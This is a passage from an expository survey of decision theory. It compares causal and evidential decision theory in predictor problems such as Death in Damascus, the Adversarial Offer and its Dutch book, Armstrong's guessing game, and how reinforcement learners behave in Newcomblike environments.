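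Schwarz then questions whether CDT recommends indecision in the third row. An undecided traveller there is certain to meet Death, so going to either city or tossing the coin would seem better to him than remaining undecided, and he keeps deliberating. Deciding to toss the coin doesn't end his deliberation either. Once he is sure that he will toss it, he no longer thinks that Death's location matches his own, so going straight to Aleppo gives him the same even chance of avoiding Death without the fee. Schwarz concludes that no choice and no state of indecision is stable under CDT in Ahmed's case.

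This contradicts Lu's calculation, in which the process settles at a probability of one half for each city and zero for the coin. Lu uses the usual method and values indecision at $500, the average of the two cities, while Schwarz values it at $0, which is what the undecided traveller can expect. Schwarz's figure is better if Death can foresee how the tie breaks, for the same reason that Plommer's bet on the pets is unfair.

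Schwarz finds the lack of a stable answer awkward but not absurd. He considers a version in which the traveller must give up both arms to use the coin. EDT might still recommend the coin, but a traveller who was sure he would use it would think that he could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz also suggests that causalists could add a rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule ranked them by what the traveller could expect in each, tossing the coin would come first. A causalist could then buy the coin, but only because of the added rule.

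### How Death could know

Lu mainly objects that the story may not make sense. If the traveller can't tell how his own deliberation will end, it is unclear how Death found out weeks ago. Lu considers two explanations. Death might have fitted a statistical model to the traveller's past behaviour, but nothing in that past resembles a warning from Death. Or Death might have simulated the traveller's reasoning, but the simulation would end in the same indecision and give no prediction.

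The second argument assumes that a simulation reproduces only the traveller's reasoning. A more detailed simulation could also reproduce whatever breaks the tie, such as a slight preference for the familiar city. Levinstein and Soares explicitly assume that Death can predict the traveller's mental coin toss, even though the traveller can detect no pattern in it. Aaronson's keystroke-guessing program shows that something like this is possible, at least when the predictor has a record to learn from. Even if Death were right only 70% of the time, an evidentialist would be willing to pay up to $200 for a coin that Death cannot predict.

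Lu also argues that people want the coin because they mistake the traveller's situation for a different one, and illustrates this with two penalty kicks. In both, a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of penalties predicts the kicker's side, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements up to the last moment, and CDT recommends the gadget because it spoils the prediction. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side as the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar the kicker without helping him score.

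The two cases do separate a cause from a correlation. But if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of unrandomised shots, kickers who use the gadget score about fifty times as often as those who don't. Someone who finds that decisive will still want the gadget after seeing how the cases differ. Lu accepts that followers of CDT do badly if the story is coherent and they can't randomise for free, but attributes this to their unlucky circumstances, as causalists also do with Newcomb's problem.

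### Risk aversion

Solomon asks whether ordinary caution could explain why an agent would want a coin. He starts from a related case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an envelope holds $40 and two boxes hold $100 between them. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, it puts all $100 in the other, and if it expects the agent to take the envelope, it splits the $100 equally between the boxes. Under standard CDT, at least one box always seems to be worth $50 or more, so the agent never takes the envelope, although only the envelope guarantees a gain.

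Lara Buchak's theory allows for risk aversion by giving less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In Solomon's example, the agent squares that chance. The agent might think it 50% likely that the predictor predicted the envelope and 25% likely that it predicted each box. Each box is then worth $31.25 to the agent, less than the envelope's $40. Causalists can therefore either adopt such a theory or dismiss the envelope's appeal as irrational caution.

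Solomon finds that this doesn't help with Ahmed's coin, because the coin is as risky as either city. In Solomon's version, the coin is free and Death can't foresee that the traveller will use it. A traveller at equilibrium thinks it equally likely that he is certain to die in Aleppo and that he is certain to live there. The coin would give him a one-half chance of death in either case, which is better than the first possibility and worse than the second. Solomon concludes that the traveller should be indifferent to using it.

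A traveller who is indifferent to a free coin will refuse one that costs a dollar. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, squaring the chance of survival makes each city worth $250 and the coin worth $249. Solomon's argument also relies on the causalist premise that the traveller's choice shouldn't change his estimate of where Death is. An evidentialist would say that a traveller who goes to Aleppo without the coin has almost certainly chosen the fatal city.

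### An evidentialist who deliberates

Deliberation can also change what EDT recommends. Ellery Eells argued that any common cause of an agent's act and the prediction must affect the act through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows these fully, the act gives no further evidence about the prediction. Simon Huttegger developed this into a process in which the probabilities of each prediction, given the different acts, gradually converge as the agent deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, this process leads an agent who follows EDT to take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

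Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, tested whether the two theories also come to agree here. In her version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays, and y the probability that he is there if the traveller flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so they are equal when x + y = 0.9.

If x and y move towards each other at the same speed, their sum stays constant and the starting point determines the outcome. A traveller who thinks Death is right 99% of the time in either city starts with x = 0.01 and y = 0.99. The sum is 1, so he ends up certain to stay. If he thought Death foresaw only 80% of escapes to Aleppo, the sum would be 0.81 and he would end up certain to flee.

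A causalist who deliberates ends up undecided instead. Khan gives the equilibrium probability of fleeing as 0.474, but her payoffs and an accuracy of 99% imply about 0.449. Her figure would be correct for a perfect predictor and a payoff table that left out the loss from fleeing for travellers who die in Aleppo. The correction doesn't affect her conclusion that EDT and CDT agree only if x and y move in a particular way and at exactly the right speed.

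The evidentialist's final beliefs are also strange. The traveller began by believing that Death is right 99% of the time, but once he is certain to stay, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. He is then using the same probabilities as a causalist, so he would turn down Ahmed's coin too. Huttegger allowed that deliberation might not remove the correlation if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. Death seems to be such a predictor, and a follower of EDT who thinks so will still buy the coin.

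## A seller who profits by predicting the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death, who gains nothing from his predictions, with a seller who profits from hers. The buyer can always walk away without losing anything, but if he follows CDT, he buys and loses money on average.

### The Adversarial Offer

The seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, and charges $1 for either. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 has money in it, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both do. The buyer knows these rules and knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time. He has no coin or other device whose result she cannot predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the Adversarial Offer.

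The box the buyer chooses is empty if the seller predicted his choice correctly, so it holds $3 only a quarter of the time. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. A follower of EDT or FDT takes this into account and buys nothing.

A follower of CDT uses the probabilities he had before treating his own choice as evidence. Let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. B1 contains money with probability p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>, and B2 with probability p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>. Since p<sub>0</sub>, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> add up to 1, these two probabilities total 1 + p<sub>0</sub>, so at least one box contains money with probability 0.5 or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and buying nothing is worth zero, so he buys.

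Once he has paid, his purchase is evidence about her prediction, so he agrees with the seller that the box he holds is 75% likely to be empty and is worth only 75 cents.

The buyer's case for buying depends entirely on averaging over the seller's possible predictions. If she predicted B1, buying B1 leaves him a dollar worse off than buying nothing, and the same goes for B2. So he cannot argue, as causalists do for taking both of Newcomb's boxes, that his choice is better whatever the prediction was.

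Oesterheld and Conitzer also think this loss is harder to excuse than a two-boxer's failure to get the million. Every decision theory does worse than some rival in some problem, since someone could pay people for following the rival. But the buyer loses money he could have kept. A seller also has a reason to set up such offers, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives away large sums for no obvious reason.

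### Any accuracy above one half

The seller can profit with much less skill if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + ε and the prize is x dollars. Under CDT, the better box is worth at least x/2 − 1, so the buyer buys whenever x is above 2. He actually gains (1/2 − ε)x − 1 on average, so the seller profits whenever x is below 2/(1 − 2ε). That limit is above 2 for any positive ε, so some prize always attracts the buyer and still makes the seller money. At 75% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $4 works.

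Hagelbarger's penny-matching machine won 53.3% of its plays. A seller with the same accuracy could set the prize at $2.07 and earn about 3 cents a sale, while a buyer who followed CDT would expect to gain at least 3.5 cents. The seller would need something like the machine's record of the player's earlier choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for rock-paper-scissors that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

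The same trap can arise in an ordinary game. Suppose a friend offers to play one round of rock-paper-scissors, paying the player $12 for a win and taking $10 for a loss. The player knows from long experience that they win 30% of rounds against this friend and lose 40%, so accepting loses them an average of 40 cents. Under CDT, however, the expected values of rock, paper and scissors add up to $2, whatever the player thinks the friend will choose. At least one of them must therefore be worth at least about 67 cents, so a player who follows CDT accepts.

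### Paying to avoid tomorrow's choice

A loss on average might not persuade a causalist, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the offer into a Dutch book, a series of deals that a person accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

Letting the buyer return the box for a small fee would not work, because a buyer who expected to return it might not buy it. Instead, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will not offer him the boxes on Tuesday. She does not try to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

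On Monday, the buyer expects that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. CDT treats a future choice like any other uncertain event, so he estimates his expected result as an outside observer would, at −$0.25. Paying $0.20 is better than that, so he pays. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The problem comes from Tuesday's choice, since a buyer who followed EDT on Monday and knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. One might object that the scheme is not a Dutch book because the seller knows more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and give them to a seller who never looks inside.

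### A coin between the boxes

Now suppose the buyer has a coin that the seller cannot predict. If he uses it to choose between the boxes, and she has filled at least one, he finds the $3 at least half the time. His average gain is therefore at least 50 cents, so a follower of EDT would toss the coin.

CDT never strictly prefers the coin because, as with Ahmed's coin in Damascus, tossing is only worth the average of the two options. The coin is free here, so a buyer who finds the boxes equally good may toss it, but he may also break the tie alphabetically. If he does that, he still follows CDT, but he buys B1 every time and loses. The seller can also remove the tie by always putting an extra cent in B1, so that a buyer who thinks each box is equally likely to hold the prize strictly prefers B1.

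Ratificationism is a stricter form of CDT that permits only ratifiable choices. The table gives the value of each option under CDT once the buyer is sure what he will do. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that the seller always predicts the buyer's plan correctly but cannot predict how the coin will land.

| The buyer is sure that he will | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Buy nothing | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
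| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Buy nothing | $2 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| Toss, and the seller fills one box at random | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Toss, and the seller leaves both boxes empty | −$1 | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |

A choice is ratifiable if no other option is worth more to a buyer who is sure he will make that choice. Without a coin, no choice is ratifiable. Even a buyer who is sure he will buy nothing expects both boxes to be full, and so wants to buy one. If the buyer can toss a coin, and the seller has to fill one box at random when she foresees a toss, then tossing is the only ratifiable choice, so a ratificationist tosses and makes money.

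### Penalties for tossing

The bottom row of the table describes a seller who fills neither box if she predicts a coin toss. She may be able to foresee that the buyer will toss a coin, even though she can't foresee how it will land. Tossing is then no longer ratifiable, because a buyer who is sure that he will toss expects two empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar. Whichever option he is sure he will take, he would now prefer a different one, so he can't use ratificationism to choose.

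Some followers of CDT will not buy from this seller. The argument that one box must have an even chance of containing money depends on her having filled at least one. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a probability r that she predicted a toss, and that otherwise she predicted a purchase, with either box equally likely. Each box then contains money with probability (1 − r)/2. Buying one looks worthwhile only if r is below one third, so a buyer who thinks the seller probably predicted a toss will decline.

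Oesterheld and Conitzer closed this gap with a seller who watches the buyer. She fills the boxes as usual, based on which box she thinks he will end up with, but removes all the money if she sees him toss a coin. In their more futuristic version, she detects the brain activity of somebody silently reciting a counting rhyme. Tossing a coin now empties the boxes, so under CDT it is worth about −$1, and a buyer who follows CDT won't do it. The original argument applies again, and he buys a box without tossing.

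| Seller's rule | CDT, settles ties without a coin | CDT, tosses when indifferent | Ratificationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | loses $0.25 | gains at least $0.50 | gains at least $0.50 |
| Fills neither box if she predicts a toss | loses $0.25 | depends on his beliefs | no ratifiable option |
| Removes the money if she sees a toss | loses $0.25 | loses $0.25 | no ratifiable option |

A seller who cannot watch the buyer could instead raise the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicion that both boxes are empty. If the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance of this, the better box still has at least a 25% chance of containing money, so a $5 prize makes it worth at least 25 cents more than its price under CDT. The seller must predict more accurately to profit with the larger prize. If she is right 90% of the time, the buyer loses 50 cents on average.

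### Whether the penalties are fair

Some critics consider it unfair to penalise a buyer for tossing a coin. A predictor could equally punish people for following EDT, or for feeling wistful as they chose, and such a problem can make any theory look bad. On this view, a fair predictor responds only to what the agent does. Neal made a similar complaint about Nozick's rule against randomising in Newcomb's problem.

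One can answer that a person's probabilities are part of what they do. If the buyer may toss a coin, he is choosing among probabilities, and a prediction of those probabilities concerns his behaviour, not his private reasons. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the seller also has a financial motive to penalise randomising. If she foresees a toss and fills one box, she loses 50 cents on average, but if she leaves both empty, she earns a dollar.

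The objection applies more strongly to the seller's ability to detect even slight randomisation. Suppose she learns about the buyer only by running a copy of his program twice, with fresh coin tosses, and leaves both boxes empty if the results differ. The chance of finding money then changes gradually with his probabilities, so by a fixed-point theorem some mix is ratifiable. In this example, the ratifiable mix is to buy each box about 24% of the time and nothing about 53% of the time, and he breaks even on average. He has no ratifiable option only if her response changes abruptly as soon as he randomises at all. A seller could respond that way if she had read his program, but not if she had only watched him choose a few times.

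### Whether anybody could predict the buyer

The best defence of CDT would be to show that its followers are too hard to predict for anyone to make the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that these buyers would have to be completely unpredictable, since the seller can profit from any accuracy above one half. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. A defender of CDT would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

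Neal suggests that his argument about Newcomb insurance, in which deliberating under CDT amounts to randomising, might apply here too, but he leaves open whether it makes the Adversarial Offer impossible. For that, the buyer's final choice would have to be almost perfectly unpredictable, because a seller who predicted it slightly better than chance could lower the prize and still profit. The argument also doesn't help a buyer who acts on his first calculation.

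Another defence is to accept that the offer is possible but deny that a decision theory has to deal with it, just as a car doesn't have to run under water. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few philosophers to accept this, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists use to show what is distinctive about their theory. Even if the offer were outside CDT's scope, people would still want a theory for predictable agents, such as AI systems whose programs determine what they do.

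### Accepting the loss

A causalist may also say that a rational person can lose money in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, which CDT is a version of. It would be odd to accept Dutch books as support for expected utility and then ignore them when they count against CDT.

The causalist can reply that choices made at different times need not fit together. Followers of CDT would pay to commit to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines them, but they take both boxes afterwards. Followers of EDT do something similar if both boxes are transparent: they would commit to one box before looking inside, but they take both after seeing the money. In each case, an event between the two choices explains the change. The examination ends the chooser's influence over the opaque box, and once the chooser has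 seen the money, the choice is no longer evidence about it. But nothing happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer's assessment changes only because he is now making Tuesday's choice.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow defends the idea that a rational agent may be led into a series of choices that turns out badly. In his example, an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has left empty the box it expects the agent to end up with, and has put $100 in the next box and −$100 in the remaining one.

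Suppose the agent has taken A. If he is sure he will swap, he thinks A holds −$100 and B holds nothing, so swapping saves him $40 after the fee. If he is sure he will keep A, he thinks A holds nothing and B holds $100, so swapping gains him $40. Under CDT, he should therefore swap whichever box he took. If the predictor is never wrong, swapping loses him $60 for certain, though he could have taken B at the start and kept it. A follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

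Gallow likens the agent at different times to different people who each act rationally but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that this cannot happen among people who all care only about the same total, as the agent does at both stages. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. The predictor expects followers of CDT to swap, so it puts −$100 in the box they take first, while followers of EDT find nothing in theirs. The set-up therefore favours followers of EDT, although both groups face the same options at the start.

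### Staying undecided

Schwarz denies that CDT tells the buyer to buy a box on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer act on the beliefs he held before deliberating, but Schwarz prefers a form of CDT in which a choice must look best at the moment of choosing. By that standard, the buyer can't rationally choose B1, B2 or nothing, so he should remain undecided.

If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than a follower of EDT who buys nothing. But this case differs from the original offer, in which the seller is right about the actual purchase 75% of the time. If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, Schwarz finds no stable choice and no stable state of indecision.

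He says that buying nothing still seems better than buying a box, though he could understand someone holding that rationality gives no verdict. In that case, a buyer who knows he is inclined to buy a box on Tuesday may reasonably pay 20 cents to protect himself from his own foolishness. CDT would then not have approved every step towards the sure loss, since it never approved the purchase. This answers the Dutch book argument, but it leaves a theory that cannot recommend keeping the money.

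### A side bet on Death

Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* builds a similar trap from Death in Damascus, but with a seller who doesn't predict anything. As the traveller chooses a city, a bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he survives. The traveller follows CDT and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he expects to gain half a unit and takes the bet.

Once the traveller has chosen, but before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him half a unit now in exchange for a promise to pay 3 units if he survives. The choice has convinced the traveller that Death will be waiting, so he accepts this offer too. The two payments of 3 units cancel out, so he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies. He cannot avoid this loss by foreseeing the second offer, because the bookmaker makes it whether or not he took the first.

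The trap works because the traveller's estimate of his chances drops as soon as he acts. If he had tossed a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would still give himself an even chance afterwards, so he would refuse the second deal and keep a bet worth half a unit.

Demski concluded that the expectations an agent uses while choosing should equal those it has after choosing, as they do under EDT. The argument covers only acts that the agent has some chance of performing, and the possible loss shrinks as that chance does. A commenter suggested that CDT could also avoid the argument because its followers might never finish deliberating. Demski later replaced the post with a more careful version, and was unsure how much weight to give Dutch books, since EDT agents also change their minds over time.

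### Choosing policies instead of acts

A causalist could modify CDT instead of defending it as it stands. One modified version, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, tells the buyer to follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. Refusing both offers is 20 cents better than paying to opt out, whatever the seller predicted, so he doesn't pay on Monday and avoids the Dutch book.

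But on Monday the seller has already made her prediction, so a plan that ends with buying a box looks best to the buyer. He follows it and loses 25 cents on average, more than the 20 cents he would have paid to opt out.

It is also unclear which earlier moment should count. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the plan he would have committed to at his first decision, he takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes Monday's decision. They see no clear way for policy-CDT to handle this, since the plan now involves two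 people.

### Caution about the seller

A buyer may find it unrealistic to assign exact probabilities to the seller's prediction. He might instead use a credal set that includes one distribution under which B1 is probably empty and another under which B2 is. If both of these probabilities exceed two-thirds and he judges each option by its worst expected result, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better under every distribution.

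Oesterheld and Conitzer present this as a promising repair. It gives up the principle, which some philosophers defend, that a rational person should always accept at least one of two complementary bets. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution obeys that principle, and the seller profits because they do.

A cautious buyer also has a reason to toss a coin. If he is certain that at least one box is full, tossing is worth at least 50 cents, while declining is worth nothing. If he thinks the seller may have foreseen the toss and left both boxes empty, he declines. His caution costs him money against a seller who predicts badly, as it does for an infra-Bayesian.

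The kind of risk aversion Solomon considers protects the buyer less reliably. If the buyer squares his chance of finding the money, a box with an even chance is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25 to him, so he declines. But once he expects to decline, he thinks each box is at least 75% likely to be full, and buying one is worth about 69 cents even after squaring. Solomon accepts a similar limit in the case with an envelope and two boxes, where an agent who is sure enough that the predictor expected the envelope prefers a box. A seller who was right 90% of the time could also tempt the risk-averse buyer by raising the prize to $5.

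### A buyer who may be the simulation

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examined what CDT advises when an agent thinks they may be a simulation inside the predictor. They compared this advice with the policy the agent would have wanted to adopt beforehand, given how the predictions depend on that policy.

If the seller runs one simulation of the buyer, and the simulation makes its own random draws, the buyer's best policy is to buy B1, B2 or nothing with probability one third each. This earns him 67 cents on average, more than always tossing a coin between the boxes, because both boxes are full whenever the simulation buys nothing. If he thinks he is equally likely to be the real buyer or the simulated one, and wants the real buyer to get the money, all three options are equally good under CDT, so the policy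 is ratifiable.

Cooper and colleagues proved that CDT can be reconciled with the best policy in this way for a wide range of problems. Their methods require the prediction to change continuously with the agent's probabilities, so they don't cover a seller who empties both boxes if he predicts any randomising. They also require the simulation's random draws to be independent of the buyer's. If the simulation reproduced the buyer's coin tosses, every box he bought would be empty, and his best policy would be to buy nothing. But a buyer who was sure he would buy nothing would still want a box, because he might be the real buyer, in which case both boxes would be full.

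## Agents that keep playing against a predictor

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer meets the seller only once. If they met every week, whether the buyer stopped buying after opening many empty boxes would depend on how the buyer learns. An agent that values each act by its beliefs about the prediction can keep losing forever, while a much simpler agent that records what each act has earned may learn to stop buying.

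### Zero, one or leave

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, devised a game that an agent following CDT never chooses to leave. In each round the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a predictor has guessed the number correctly, the player loses 1 and plays another round. If the guess is wrong, the player gains 3 and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with no gain or loss.

Let q be the player's probability that the guess is "zero". Under CDT, saying "one" is worth 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, and saying "zero" is worth 3 − 4q. These values add up to 2 for any q, so the better option is worth at least 1. Later rounds cannot lower this estimate, because the player can always leave. Leaving now is worth 0, so the player stays. Against a perfect predictor, the player keeps playing forever and loses 1 in every round.

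The player may remember every round and still keep playing. A record of past guesses can change q, but the estimate is at least 1 for every q. The losses are evidence that the guess matches whatever the player says, but CDT's calculation can't include this fact because it uses the same q to value both numbers. Armstrong points out that the same player could easily learn that the predictor predicts everybody else perfectly.

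A player with a fair coin that the predictor could not foresee would do well to keep playing. It would lose one round on average before winning, for an average total of 3 − 1 = 2. More generally, if the predictor is right with probability α in each round, a player who never quits loses α/(1 − α) rounds on average before winning.

| Predictor's accuracy | Average result per round | Average total |
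|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.6 | −6 |
| 99% | −0.96 | −96 |
| 100% | −1 | unlimited loss |

Playing is therefore worthwhile only if the predictor is right less than 75% of the time. After losing several rounds in a row, an agent that follows EDT or FDT would suspect that the predictor is more accurate than that and stop playing.

### Revising the causal model

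A defender of CDT can reply that the fault lies in the player's model of the world. A decision theory turns beliefs into choices, and forming accurate beliefs is a separate task. After fifty straight losses, a sensible player would have included the match between choice and guess in its model. Sjölander's definition of CDT allows this, because it has the agent maximise expected utility under its own causal model, which may differ from reality. A player who came to believe that speaking determines the guess would value each number at −1 and leave, while still following CDT.

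But that belief is false if the predictor guesses first. In the true model, the player's way of thinking produces both the guess and the choice. A follower of CDT can know this, but it cuts the link between an act and its causes when it values the act, so it doesn't use that knowledge. The reply therefore saves the player's money by giving the player a less accurate picture of the world, which is an awkward way to defend a theory of rational choice.

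Further deliberation doesn't help much either. In Skyrms's model, the player settles at q = 1/2, where each number still seems to be worth 1. This counts against the view of some defenders that a player who kept switching between the two numbers would give up and leave. Leaving also isn't ratifiable, since even a player who is sure of leaving thinks one of the numbers is worth at least 1.

In Armstrong's follow-up proposal, *ACDT* ("(a)causal decision theory"), the agent learns the useful model from experience. CDT represents the world as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and removes the arrows that lead into the decision. An ACDT agent removes them too, but then considers adding arrows from the decision to anything else in the graph, including the predictor's past guess. It keeps whichever graph gives the best predictions and chooses as CDT would in that graph. Armstrong takes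 no position on whether an arrow to the past guess represents backward causation or a predictor.

This can work quickly in the guessing game. Suppose the agent starts 99% sure that the guess is independent of its choice, with an even chance of a match in each round, and gives 1% to a graph in which they always match. Each loss doubles the odds of this second graph. After seven losses the agent thinks that graph more likely than not, puts the chance of another match at 78%, and leaves. An agent that believed it was choosing at random would likewise learn that its supposedly random choices were not independent of the guess.

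ACDT has several weaknesses, most of which Armstrong acknowledges. The agent needs repeated experience, or evidence that what happened to similar agents also applies to it, so it may do badly in a first encounter. It can also consider causal links that don't exist. For example, a homeowner who receives the blackmail letter about termites would have to consider whether paying affects the termites, and might need many such letters to rule this out.

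Experience also doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An ACDT agent normally refuses to pay, because on heads it makes no decision from which to draw an arrow. Armstrong suggests drawing the arrows from the agent's policy or program instead. One reader objected to treating causation as so flexible, and found it easier to be uncertain about which decision theory is right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach, in which Bayesian agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world.

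### Rewards that depend on the policy

Most reinforcement learning agents don't use a causal graph. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep a running estimate of how much each action earns and adjust it after every reward. The usual theory of these agents assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of each reward and each next state. Bell and colleagues let these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, and called this a Newcomblike decision process.

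One of their examples is a driverless car. Suppose its makers test it by choosing a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful style may perform better. But once many such cars are on the road and other drivers know they are careful, those drivers cut them off more often, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it was in the test.

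In this version of Newcomb's problem, p is the agent's probability of taking one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, while taking both pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise. For any fixed p, taking both boxes therefore pays 5 more on average than taking one. But the agent's policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

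Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Their argument has three steps.

1. If the policy settles down, so do the average rewards, because they depend on the policy.
2. If the agent keeps trying every action now and then, its estimates approach those averages.
3. The agent increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it abandons any action that earns less than another under the current policy.

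The policy can therefore last only if every action it uses is among the best, given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only policy that meets this condition is to take both boxes every time. An agent that takes one box 99% of the time earns an average of 9.9 when it takes one box and 14.9 when it takes both. So it starts taking both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the agent ends up with 5 a round instead of 10.

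This happens because the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the result of each random draw, so it doesn't foresee the rare occasions when the agent experiments with taking both boxes. If it foresaw every act perfectly, taking one box would yield 10 and taking both would yield 5, and an ordinary learner would find the better option. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor that knows only the policy more realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities.

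The condition is weaker for an agent that stops exploring, since only the actions it still takes need to have equal value. Always taking one box meets this condition, because the agent no longer learns what taking both would pay. Whether the agent settles on one box depends on what it was doing when it stopped exploring.

In matching pennies, the theorem's result benefits the evader. If the predictor reads the evader's policy and plays a best response, tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy, so a learning evader that converges must converge to it.

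### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change continuously with the policy. A learner may still fail to reach it. An ε-greedy learner takes the action it estimates to be best, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it experiments. In Death in Damascus, with 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, the only ratifiable policy is to visit each city half the time. The ε-greedy learner always favours one city heavily, so it can't settle on that policy. It may switch favourites often enough to visit each city equally over a long period, but Death always knows which one it currently favours. With ε at 1%, it survives about 2% of the time.

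A softmax learner can settle on a mix of actions. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e<sup>Q/β</sup>, where Q is its estimate of the action's value and β, the temperature, falls over time. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the actions, and at a low one it strongly favours the action with the highest estimate.

Bell and colleagues tested this learner on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The best policy is also the only ratifiable one. It goes to Aleppo two times in three and earns 6.67 on average. The temperature after n rounds was n<sup>−c</sup>, so a larger exponent c meant faster cooling. They ran the learner 20,000 times for each exponent in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each exponent between 0.5 and 0.55 in steps of 0.005. A run counted as a success if the estimate for Aleppo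 was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. (A learner stuck on going to Aleppo every time would have an estimate of about 5.)

The learner reliably found the right mix if it cooled slowly enough, and the success rate had a consistent kink at an exponent of 0.5. Fast cooling is risky because it makes the learner more sensitive to small differences between its two estimates. With an exponent of 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 rounds is about 0.08, and the learner goes to Aleppo twice as often as Damascus only if the estimates differ by about 0.05. At lower temperatures the difference must be even smaller, so a run of luck can push the learner almost entirely towards one city.

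Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, an agent chooses among three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Near that policy, whichever action the agent slightly favours gives a slightly higher reward, so the agent comes to favour it more. Bell and colleagues, who named the problem, proved that a softmax learner that keeps exploring almost surely never settles on a policy.

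Bell and colleagues suspected that learning agents also never settle in a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors, but did not manage to prove it. In this game a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing rock gives a draw every time, but when the agent tries paper, it wins, so it moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is the even mix, which loses 3 points a round on average, although any fixed choice would lose nothing. In five plotted runs, ε-greedy learners with ε at 1% kept moving between the three actions and stayed with each for longer and longer. Five softmax runs also failed to settle.

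### Learning to leave

A learner of this kind has no belief about the predictor's guess in Armstrong's game. If the predictor foresees every act, choosing either number always yields −1, so after trying each a few times the learner prefers leaving, which yields 0. Armstrong's agent sees the same losses but uses them only to revise q. The learner must face the game repeatedly, however, because leaving ends it.

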